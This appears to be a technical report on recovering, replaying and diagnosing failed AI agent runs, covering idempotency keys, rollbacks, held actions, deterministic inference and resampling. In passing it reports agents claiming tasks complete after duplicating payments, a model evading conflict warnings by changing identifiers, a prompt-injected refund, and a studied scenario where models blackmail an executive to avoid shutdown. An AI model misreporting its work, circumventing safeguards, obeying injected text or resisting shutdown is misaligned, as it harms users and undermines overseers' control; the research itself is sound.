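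Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed cloud resources. They tried both acting before recording the action and recording it before acting, and each time injected a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and recording first in 93. These are failure rates for a crash at the worst possible moment. If the gap between the steps lasts two seconds in a ten-minute run, a crash at a random time will rarely fall within it. However, if the agent's record of a payment lies inside the recovery boundary, an operator who restores a checkpoint from before the payment will always erase that record, even without a crash.

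The order in which the system records and performs an action determines whether it risks skipping the action or repeating it. A supplier who hasn't received $400 will usually complain, so recording first may be safer for invoices. A duplicate alert about a failing pump is better than a missed one, so sending the alert before recording it may be safer.

### Request identifiers

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $400 is not. A service can make payments idempotent by accepting an identifier, called an idempotency key, with each request. It stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without moving any money.

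*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much this helps, using simulated services with faults such as lost replies and requests delivered twice. Under the original rules, only 2 of the 11 operations that needed a key accepted one, and agents duplicated an effect in 28% of runs. When all 11 accepted a key, with no other change, the rate fell to 4%. The models used keys without special prompting, and none of the 432 delayed requests that an agent retried with the original key led to a duplicate. In two other cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

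Li's agents still had their conversation, which contained the key. A rollback to before the payment deletes both, so the restored agent has to come up with a key again. Models can be unreliable at this even when they can see the old key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models a valid key and a spare one, and changed only the spare's description. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. In a small pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, a weaker model bypassed the system's conflict warnings by giving the same operation a new identifier.

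The key should therefore come from software that a rollback doesn't affect. One option is to compute it from the content of the request, so that the same payment always gets the same key. In a retrospective test on the 30 harmful recoveries, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* found that content-based keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them. In 30 runs, most of which had no harm to prevent, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. A supplier may well send two separate invoices for $400, and a key based on payee and amount would block the second payment. A key based on the invoice number would avoid this, since the number stays the same across a rollback and differs between invoices. This only works for actions that have such a number, and somebody has to choose the right field for each tool.

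Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business tools, has services store each key for 24 hours by default. If an operator noticed an error on Monday and restored a checkpoint from Friday, the key would give no protection, because the service would treat it as new.

Even when a key prevents an action from being repeated, the agent may not know whether the action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted tool calls at set points and compared several versions of the software that runs them. The full version, which combined keys with a saved list of actions and a check with the receiving service after each crash, repeated none of 200 actions, against 117 of 200 in simpler versions. Without the check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether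 the action had taken effect. An invoice agent in that position would avoid paying twice but couldn't close the invoice. The full version also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards. An agent can both avoid duplicates and find out whether its action took effect only if the outside service honours keys and answers queries about past requests.

### Checking before trying again

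If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check the bank's records before it pays again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that forces this check after an unclear failure. The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting tested. The strongest current models mostly check unprompted. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six frontier models in Li's tests duplicated the request in 0.5% of runs.

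The same models created duplicates in 56% of runs in which the request was merely slow. The agent checked, found no payment and sent another, and then both went through. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Until the slow request arrives, the records look exactly as they would if it had been lost. An agent that always completes the task must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend a slow one if the delay is long enough.

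Waiting is reliable only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised that share to only 84%.

Being able to look up past requests can even make agents less careful. The frontier models Li tested duplicated 13% of actions on a service with no such lookup, compared with 28% to 31% on services that had one. They usually asked the human operator when they had no lookup, but trusted its out-of-date answer when they did. Agents that had duplicated something reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, so an operator who reads only the closing message will usually miss the duplication.

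After a rollback, the operator can also tell the agent which of its actions still stand in the outside world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents just after they had changed a database, then varied whether the database kept the change and whether the agent's message reported success or an error. When the change was in place, agents completed 49% of tasks with a truthful success message and 38% with a false error. When it wasn't, they completed 45% with a truthful error and 28% with a false success message. A rollback usually omits the payment from the history rather than falsely reporting that it failed, so the size of the effect may differ. But the results support adding a plain note to the restored conversation, for example that the bank paid this invoice under reference A. In another experiment,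 a truthful note about an earlier mistake raised the share of remaining items that agents got right from 51% to 66%.

### Compensating actions

Some outside systems keep old versions of their data. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a snapshot can restore such data, while other effects need a compensating action, such as refunding a payment or cancelling a booking.

Database researchers call a series of steps with matching compensations a saga. Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a guide from a company that makes software for long-running programs, shows one for a travel agent. Each booking tool adds its cancellation to a list before it makes the booking, so a crash between the two can't leave a booking without a cancellation. If a later step fails permanently, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order, cancelling the flight before the hotel. The program may try to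 cancel something it never booked, so Restate advises making each cancellation safe to repeat and able to cope when there is nothing to cancel.

A saga works only if the outside service offers a way to reverse the action and someone writes code that calls it correctly. It also needs an accurate list of the actions that took effect, which a careless rollback erases. An agent that cleans up without this list can do more damage. In three of the cases in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, the agent emptied a shopping basket that the user had filled before the run began.

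Compensation rarely puts everything back as it was. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a supplier may take a week to return money that the company needs today. Other people can respond to the original action in the meantime. Li counts a refunded duplicate charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

### Holding actions back

The alternative is to delay the outside action until a person or a test has approved the work that led to it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. In the paper's travel example, the agent makes the hotel and flight reservations immediately because it can cancel them. The system holds the confirmation email and sends the agent a message that the email is queued. It then sends the email if the whole booking succeeds and deletes it otherwise.

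They compared several methods in 500 trials where the work failed or became outdated and the email should never have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Holding the email | 0 |
| Holding, but with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so holding did not achieve its result by blocking everything. The last row shows that one wrong tool label removes most of the protection, so the system depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. It also cannot control actions that reach the outside world by another route, such as a script that the agent writes and runs itself.

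*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds every outgoing action in an outbox until the system has examined the task as a whole. This can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent looking into an outage might read logs that contain a password, summarise them and post the summary to a team chat. Each action is routine, but the chat message may include the password. Cordon blocked the harmful action in all 45 of its test workflows, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed both the workflows and the system, so the perfect score may not carry over to other tasks.

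Holding an action requires nothing from the outside service, so it suits email and older systems without keys. But the agent can't use the result until the action is carried out. The invoice agent can't fetch a receipt for a payment that is still waiting, so either it stops there or the reviewer has to approve the payment before the job is complete.

Two things can still go wrong after an action is approved. When a task releases several actions, they go out one at a time, so a payment may succeed while the email that should accompany it fails. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software on the agent's side can't prevent this, because the outside services would have to support a joint commitment and most don't. The outbox program can also crash after sending something but before recording it, which is the output commit problem again. In that case, Cordon resends only if it has evidence that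 the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the action for audit or compensation. Delaying actions gives people time to catch a bad one, but releasing an approved action exactly once still requires an idempotency key or a reliable way to check whether it has already happened.

### A log that survives the rollback

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint leaves the log unchanged. If the restored agent attempts an irreversible action, a second language model compares that action with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that express intent, such as the payee and the amount.

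If the new request means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and sends nothing. The restored invoice agent would ask for a payment under reference B, receive the bank's original confirmation for reference A, and carry on to the receipt. If the request differs in substance, say because it names another supplier, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The request can go ahead only as an explicit fork, a new branch of the run with its own label. (The design also covers approvals that the agent has already used up.)

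This directly addresses the failure that the new reference number caused at the simulated bank, and it needs no cooperation from the outside service. The fork rule also suits oversight, because people often roll an agent back so that it will do something different. The rule allows that and leaves a record that the agent acted twice from the same point.

However, Zheng and colleagues did not build ACRFence for their paper, so their experiment demonstrates the problem but does not test the solution. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived. If it wrongly treats two $400 invoices as one, the agent gets a confirmation for a payment that never happened. If it misses a match, the supplier gets paid twice. The log also has no result to return when the bank acts but its reply never arrives. These open questions justify more research on recovery than it has received.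 *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving it than on governing or recovering it.

### What nobody can take back

Mistaken payments and bookings are easier to correct than disclosures of information, because a later transaction can offset an earlier one. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, deleting the message from the sender's mailbox or sending an apology doesn't undo the disclosure to someone who has read it. A request key would prevent a second copy from going out, and the operator could use a log to see what the first contained.

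A company can make a leaked password useless within minutes by replacing it, although it still has to find out whether anyone used it before then. It can't do the same for its customers' names and addresses, or for a medical history. Of the methods above, only holding the message could have helped, and only if the reviewer had noticed the wrong address before releasing it.

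## Can a run be replayed exactly?

If an investigator reruns the invoice agent with the same invoice and instructions to see it misread the $400 invoice again, the new run will rarely reproduce the original. For much the same reason, the restored agents that Zheng and colleagues tested wrote new payment orders instead of repeating the old ones.

### Why a second run takes another path

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt should give the same output. Some models no longer offer this setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude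 Sonnet 5 accepts requests that specify a temperature but ignores the value.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't make agents repeat a run exactly either. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, half of them at temperature zero. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the agent had to add a method to Django, a popular web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different first commands. In the first run, the agent looked in only one file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

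An agent's tools can also return different results from those in the original run. A supplier may have changed its bank details since then, or a web page may have moved. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that varying tool results can make two runs diverge even if the model is deterministic. The change may be hard to spot. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one model's standard prompt included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs that would otherwise have matched came out different, and the mismatches looked like a hardware fault.

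Retries change the number of steps in a run as well as their content. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran medical agents five times on each task with identical inputs. In three of the tasks, one model placed a referral in four of the five runs. In the fifth, it wrote a malformed request, repeated the error when it retried, and never placed the referral. Someone who reran one of those failed runs would probably see a normal referral and find nothing to investigate.

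These differences accumulate over a run. For the least consistent of the four models that Mehta tested, agreement between pairs of runs fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.13 at the third.

### How rounding changes an answer

The variation at temperature zero comes largely from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions for every token.

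Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that when the same prompt gets different answers, the main cause is usually how servers batch requests. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which run thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. But repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results. The result for a single row of numbers did change when the chip processed that row together with others. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

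Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same pattern at temperature zero on their own machine. When they sent one request at a time, each of 12 test settings produced the same text in all 20 repetitions. When they added other traffic, 4 of the 12 settings produced more than one version.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect at temperature zero by running four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, the worst-affected model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On a larger mathematics test, over 90% of its answers diverged at some point when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used the more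 precise 32-bit format.

Such tiny errors matter because the two most likely next words are sometimes almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead and continued from there.

Cooper and colleagues turned this into a rough prediction. A token flips if rounding error favors the second of the two leading candidates by more than the gap between them. If that happens with probability *p* at each token, the chance that an answer of *L* tokens diverges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, the same formula as for a rare result over repeated rollbacks. With *p* at 0.3%, an answer of 300 tokens has about a 59% chance of diverging, and one of 1,000 tokens about 95%. An agent's run can be far longer. Extra precision reduces *p* but doesn't eliminate it.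 Cooper and colleagues found that the frequency of near-ties is proportional to the size of the gap, so making the rounding error ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

### Making the model repeat itself

Engineers can remove the effect entirely by fixing the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an early version of this method for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. The main drawback was speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing exact repetition could cut the output speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests this may be why operators mostly used the technique for debugging and verification.

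Deterministic serving has since become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast calculation routines are already unaffected by batch size, and that results vary because servers switch between routines as the load changes. Detent fixes the choice of routine in advance. On two open models, it took 4% to 17% more time per token than a normal server, while the servers' own deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. Without Detent or a deterministic mode, changing only the load altered 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems.

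Detent's guarantee applies only if the model, server software, hardware and chosen settings all stay the same. Cooper and colleagues address the hardware condition with routines that add numbers in the same order on any chip. They compared outputs across three generations of Nvidia chips, using 12 pairings of model and test. One problem in total still produced different text, compared with 31% to 100% of the problems in each pairing without these routines.

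An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers can therefore feasibly repeat the model's output exactly. A company that rents a closed model can't install these fixes and depends on the provider to offer them. Even with a repeatable model, the investigator would need the bank, the mailbox and the supplier's website to respond as they did the first time.

### Recording the answers instead

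The usual way around both problems is to replay the model's and the tools' answers from a recording, as Chronicle does. Chawla and Koul call each recorded point a boundary, and a developer marks each one with one line of code. At each boundary, Chronicle removes secrets and saves an envelope with the input, the output and details such as the model version.

Chronicle labels envelopes by name and order, so the envelopes for the model's first two calls are labeled agent[1] and agent[2]. During a replay, the third crossing of a boundary gets that boundary's third envelope. If the new run crosses a replayed boundary more or fewer times than the original did, Chronicle stops with an error.

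*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that matches requests by content instead. It computes a fingerprint of the full request, including the prompt and the list of tools, and returns the saved response only if the fingerprint is the same. In permissive mode, it sends requests with no match to the live model. In strict mode, it compares the new run with the record event by event and stops at the first difference. This exposes code that reads the clock or generates its own random identifiers, which could otherwise change the run unnoticed. Nakajima claims only that the log can be replayed exactly, not that the agent would behave the same way if it ran again.

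Replay depends on what the recording includes and how it is organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) compared three ways of keeping the records of 44 runs in which agents developed trading strategies. An AI auditor could replay the decisions in all 44 runs when intermediate results were stored by stage and linked to one another, but in none when the same files lacked this organisation or when only the final results were kept.

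### Chronicle step by step

In one of Chronicle's six test incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of stock, but a mix-up between dollars and shares led its tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer's fix is a guard in the tool that refuses orders above a set value. The table shows what runs in each kind of replay.

| Boundary | Original run | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
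|---|---|---|---|
| agent[1]: the model requests the sale | Live | Recorded output | Recorded output |
| place_order[1]: the tool places the order | Live, sells 1,000 shares | Recorded confirmation | New code runs on the recorded order and refuses it |
| agent[2]: the model responds to the result | Live | Recorded output | Live |

A full replay can't test the guard because it runs only the ordinary code between the boundaries. It returns the tool's recorded confirmation whether or not the guard exists.

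Cut-point replay does test the guard. The developer adds a check that the tool refused the order, which turns the incident into a test the team can run after every software change. In all six incidents, this test failed on the original code, passed on the guarded code and still passed after harmless edits. A baseline that replayed every boundary from the record failed on all three versions because it always returned the original unsafe result.

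Recording took about 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call, and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. Chawla and Koul also timed calls to a small real model with recording on and off, and the difference was too small to distinguish from the model's normal variation. Full replays of the six incidents were identical in all 20 repetitions.

To find out how sensitive the tests were, Chawla and Koul made 192 altered copies (mutants) of the guarded tools, each with one small change, such as a different comparison sign or number. The cut-point tests caught 51 of them and the baseline caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 31 changed only details that the tests are designed not to check, such as a status label. The other 110 either changed code that the recorded order never reached or left the guard's decision on that order unchanged. None of the 141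 let the recorded unsafe action through.

Those 110 survivors show how little a single recording covers. A test built from a $190,000 order doesn't check whether the guard would also stop a $20,000 one, so a later edit could weaken the guard for smaller orders and the test would still pass. A team that relies on such tests should add its own cases near the guard's limit.

The benchmark is also easier than real incidents. Chawla and Koul replaced the models in their six agents with simple programs that always give the same output. The 20 identical repetitions therefore confirm that the replay mechanism works, but don't test it on recordings of a real model, whose output varies. They wrote the incidents, guards and checks themselves, and each incident has only three steps, with no loops, retries or teams of agents.

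Chronicle can also miss some differences. Its count check doesn't detect that two tools have swapped places if each runs the usual number of times. A call that nobody marked as a boundary runs live during every replay, so if a developer forgot to mark the function that emails a supplier, each replay would send another email. Chronicle also can't record tools that run in parallel, or reproduce a recorded crash while replaying the call that caused it. The inability to reproduce crashes is a problem for oversight because many incidents begin with a failed call.

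### What a replay can tell an overseer

A complete recording is enough to establish what happened. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor doesn't need the model to produce the same output again, as long as the records link each result to its inputs, the tools used and the checks it passed. In the invoice case, a replay could show whether the $4,000 first appeared in the text extracted from the invoice, in the model's output or in the code that prepared the payment.

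A replay can also test a safeguard that didn't exist when the run took place. *PACE* (2026), a system that limits what agents may do with their tools, feeds stored model outputs back through its rules and checks each decision to allow or block an action. A separate mode calls the model again, and its results are reported as a "non-deterministic replication" instead of a replay.

However, exact replay can't show what the agent would have done after the safeguard blocked the sale. The recorded run continues as if the sale had gone through, so its later model outputs no longer fit. Only a live model call can respond to the refusal, and that response is a new sample. The agent might report the problem, or it might split the sale into ten smaller orders that each pass the safeguard. Continuing the run with a live call may be impossible if the recording keeps only the readable text. Anthropic tells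 developers to return the model's reasoning blocks complete and unmodified when they continue a run with tool results, and its servers reject requests in which those blocks have been edited.

Exact replay also cannot explain why the model chose the action. The recording may contain some of the model's reasoning, but the replay only returns it unchanged. To find out whether a misleading line in the invoice caused the error, someone would have to change that line and let the model respond again.

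Exact replay also can't show how likely the action was. Twenty identical replays of the $4,000 request will all repeat the mistake, whether the model makes it once in a thousand attempts or every other time. Deterministic inference can confirm that a model produced a logged output if someone disputes the log, but it doesn't help estimate the probability because it repeats the same random choices. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that five runs with a fixed random seed are one draw repeated. Estimating the probability requires fresh draws from the same point in the run.

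## What does resampling a suspicious step show?

To find out whether the invoice agent's request for $4,000 on a $400 invoice was a fluke, an investigator can rerun that step *n* times and label each result bad or acceptable. Each run uses the same model version, prefix and settings as the original, with no fixed random seed. The share of bad results estimates how likely the model was to make the mistake at that point.

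The investigator should decide how to sort the results before looking at them. A program can easily check whether a request exceeds the invoice total, but the sorting rule also has to cover less clear cases. For example, the agent might ask for $4,000 and add that the figure looks odd. The investigator should leave the original run out of the count, because they picked this step for its bad outcome.

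### What forty samples can establish

If 12 of 40 samples ask for too much, the estimated rate is 30%. A second batch of 40 would probably give a somewhat different number, so the estimate needs a margin of error. One standard choice is the Wilson interval, which Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies to resampled agent runs:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

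Here *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of samples, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 in 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. That is enough to rule out a freak event, but not to tell whether the agent makes this mistake one time in five or nearly every other time.

If none of the 40 samples is bad, the true rate of bad samples could still be about 7%. At a true rate *p*, the chance of 40 clean samples is (1 − *p*)^40, which equals 5% when *p* is 7.2%. By the same 5% standard, ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean samples, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

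A rare action can still be serious. If the agent overpays once in a thousand times and handles 5,000 similar invoices a month, the company should expect about five overpayments a month. Emailing out a customer list is serious even if it happens only once. A low rate does indicate that nothing in this prefix makes the mistake likely. Rewording the instructions may then achieve little, and a spending cap in the payment tool is probably a better remedy.

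### A bad step that looks normal

Now suppose all 40 samples ask for $4,000. The agent may have misread the invoice two steps earlier and noted a total of $4,000. Given that note, asking for $4,000 is sensible, and a reviewer who looks only at the request will find nothing odd about it. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, and its call to the refund tool in the next step only carries out that decision.

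To find the earlier cause, the investigator can resample from several points and let each continuation run as far as the request. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Resampled from | Continuations that ask for too much, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Opening the mailbox | 9 |
| Reading the invoice and noting the total | 8 |
| Looking up the supplier | 40 |
| Requesting approval | 40 |

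Opening the mailbox appears to matter as much as reading the invoice, even though nothing went wrong when the agent opened the mailbox. This is because every continuation from the mailbox reads the invoice again and may read it correctly. Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule handles this by picking the latest step where resampling still changes the outcome by more than sampling error could explain. In the table, that step is reading the invoice.

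Some failures require two mistakes, such as misreading the total and then skipping a comparison with the purchase order. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the overpayment, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone, and their shares of the blame add up to about 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each step adds to the failure rate across different combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. So far Shah has validated the method only on artificial processes with known causes.

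In real runs there may be no single step to find. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from a given prefix with its chance of failing from the start, using small open models on tasks such as calendar changes and refunds. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point partway through where failure set in. Another 5 traced back to the starting point, which suggests the model wasn't capable enough for the task. The remaining 7 gave unstable results when repeated.

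### Which sentence mattered

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and researchers can resample it sentence by sentence. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) explains why this is misleading about which sentences matter. If a plan in sentence 10 makes a calculation in sentence 80 almost inevitable, a model that has to answer right after sentence 10 still hasn't done the calculation and answers badly. The plan therefore looks useless, and its effect on the answer is attributed to the calculation.

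Their alternative, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish. For a sentence *S*, they generate 100 continuations that keep *S* and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence *T* in its place. They discard continuations in which *T* means much the same as *S*, judged by a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. They then compare the final answers in the two groups:

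importance(*S*) = *D*( answers with *S* replaced ‖ answers with *S* kept )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the second, then adds up the results. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If an outcome occurs 60% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18.

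Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 responses from one 14-billion-parameter model to ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation, whereas the forced-answer method had ranked calculations highest. Their finding fits Shah's refund example, in that the visible operation often follows from a choice the model made earlier.

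### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the idea in it. If the sentence "I should threaten him" is replaced, the model may write something similar three sentences later, and the outcome will then be the same even if the idea was decisive. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience by resampling from that sentence onward and finding the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until no close match appears. Their stricter measure of importance, "counterfactual++", uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

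Macar and colleagues tested both measures on a blackmail scenario adapted from an Anthropic study. The model plays an email agent at a fictional company. It learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six types, ranging from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

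Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They were the easiest type to remove, taking about one to four rounds, and the divergence after their removal was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, that is a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Under the simpler measure, all types of sentence had scored about equally.

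Macar and colleagues think the survival sentences in these transcripts are more likely to be rationalisations, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. They describe this as a null finding, not as proof about what happens inside the model. The threat of a shutdown could also still influence the model without appearing in its reasoning, because removing the sentence leaves the email about the wipe in the prompt. To test that, an investigator would have to change the emails.

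Another of their experiments found an unstated influence of this kind. They picked 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the same model longer and longer portions of it, without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. When an influence is spread across many steps like this, resampling any single step will show little of it.

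### Handwritten edits

An investigator can also test a step by rewriting it. This takes less compute than resampling until the model produces a suitable alternative, but the results can be misleading. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause into the reasoning from the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing one. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model in another context. They got the rest by resampling the model at that point and keeping sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

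The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The difference was smaller in the text right next to the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, about 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones led to an immediate change of plan, which suggests that models often returned to the original plan after a handwritten edit.

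An investigator might write "I should double-check the total" into the invoice agent's reasoning and find that the agent still requests $4,000. This doesn't show that double-checking would not have helped. The inserted sentence may have had no effect because the model would not have written it itself, and some models can detect such insertions.

### Testing a suspected cause

Developers debugging an agent usually want to know which step to fix. Language models are poor at identifying that step from the log. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people have marked the decisive error. Some of the difficulty comes from the benchmark. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of its cases in *DoVer* and found the marked step uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans in one run and each plan had its own mistake.

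Their system, DoVer, tests whether the suspected cause is correct. They tried it mainly on Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent gives instructions to helpers such as a web-browsing agent. A language model splits the failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, proposes a mistake in each part, and writes a corrected plan or instruction. DoVer then restores the checkpoint at the suspected step, inserts the correction and continues the run. It does this three times for each correction.

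| Tasks | Corrections tested | Runs that then succeeded | Cause supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general assistance), mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics), another framework | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

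Ma and colleagues counted a suspected cause as supported if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but still made little or no progress. In one refuted case, DoVer's suspected cause was that the browsing agent had failed to open a file. The agent had already opened it, so telling it to do so changed nothing.

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the suspected step was harmless.

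### Repair or luck?

A successful repair is also hard to interpret, because the run might have succeeded on a second try without any correction. Ma and colleagues ran each correction three times to reduce the effect of chance, but they don't report how often the same checkpoints led to success without a correction.

*MASIF* (2026) made that comparison on seven combinations of agent system and task. On the GSMPlus mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when restored and continued unchanged, and adding a repair brought no clear benefit. The two studies used different models and chose their steps differently, so subtracting *MASIF*'s 42% from DoVer's 49% would not show how much DoVer's corrections helped. Still, most of DoVer's best result could be luck. If every failed run had a 42% chance of succeeding on a retry, a useless correction would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three test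 about 38% of the time. In four of *MASIF*'s seven combinations, however, repairs rescued substantially more runs than unchanged continuations did.

The risk of blaming the wrong step is greater when an investigator tries several corrections and keeps the best. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if any one of *K* proposed replacements leads to success. If each continuation has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, a step that didn't cause the failure has a 41% chance of being blamed after five replacements.

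Luck plays a smaller part in harder tasks. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs, mostly on difficult web tasks, from three agent frameworks. They compared several ways of trying again:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start over with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start over after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
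| Continue from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Continue from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Continue from a suspicious step, with advice on the problem | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method repaired almost three times as many failures as starting over, with a third of the attempts. This is good evidence that the choice of step and the advice together helped more than just trying again. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because no control continued from the same suspicious step without advice.

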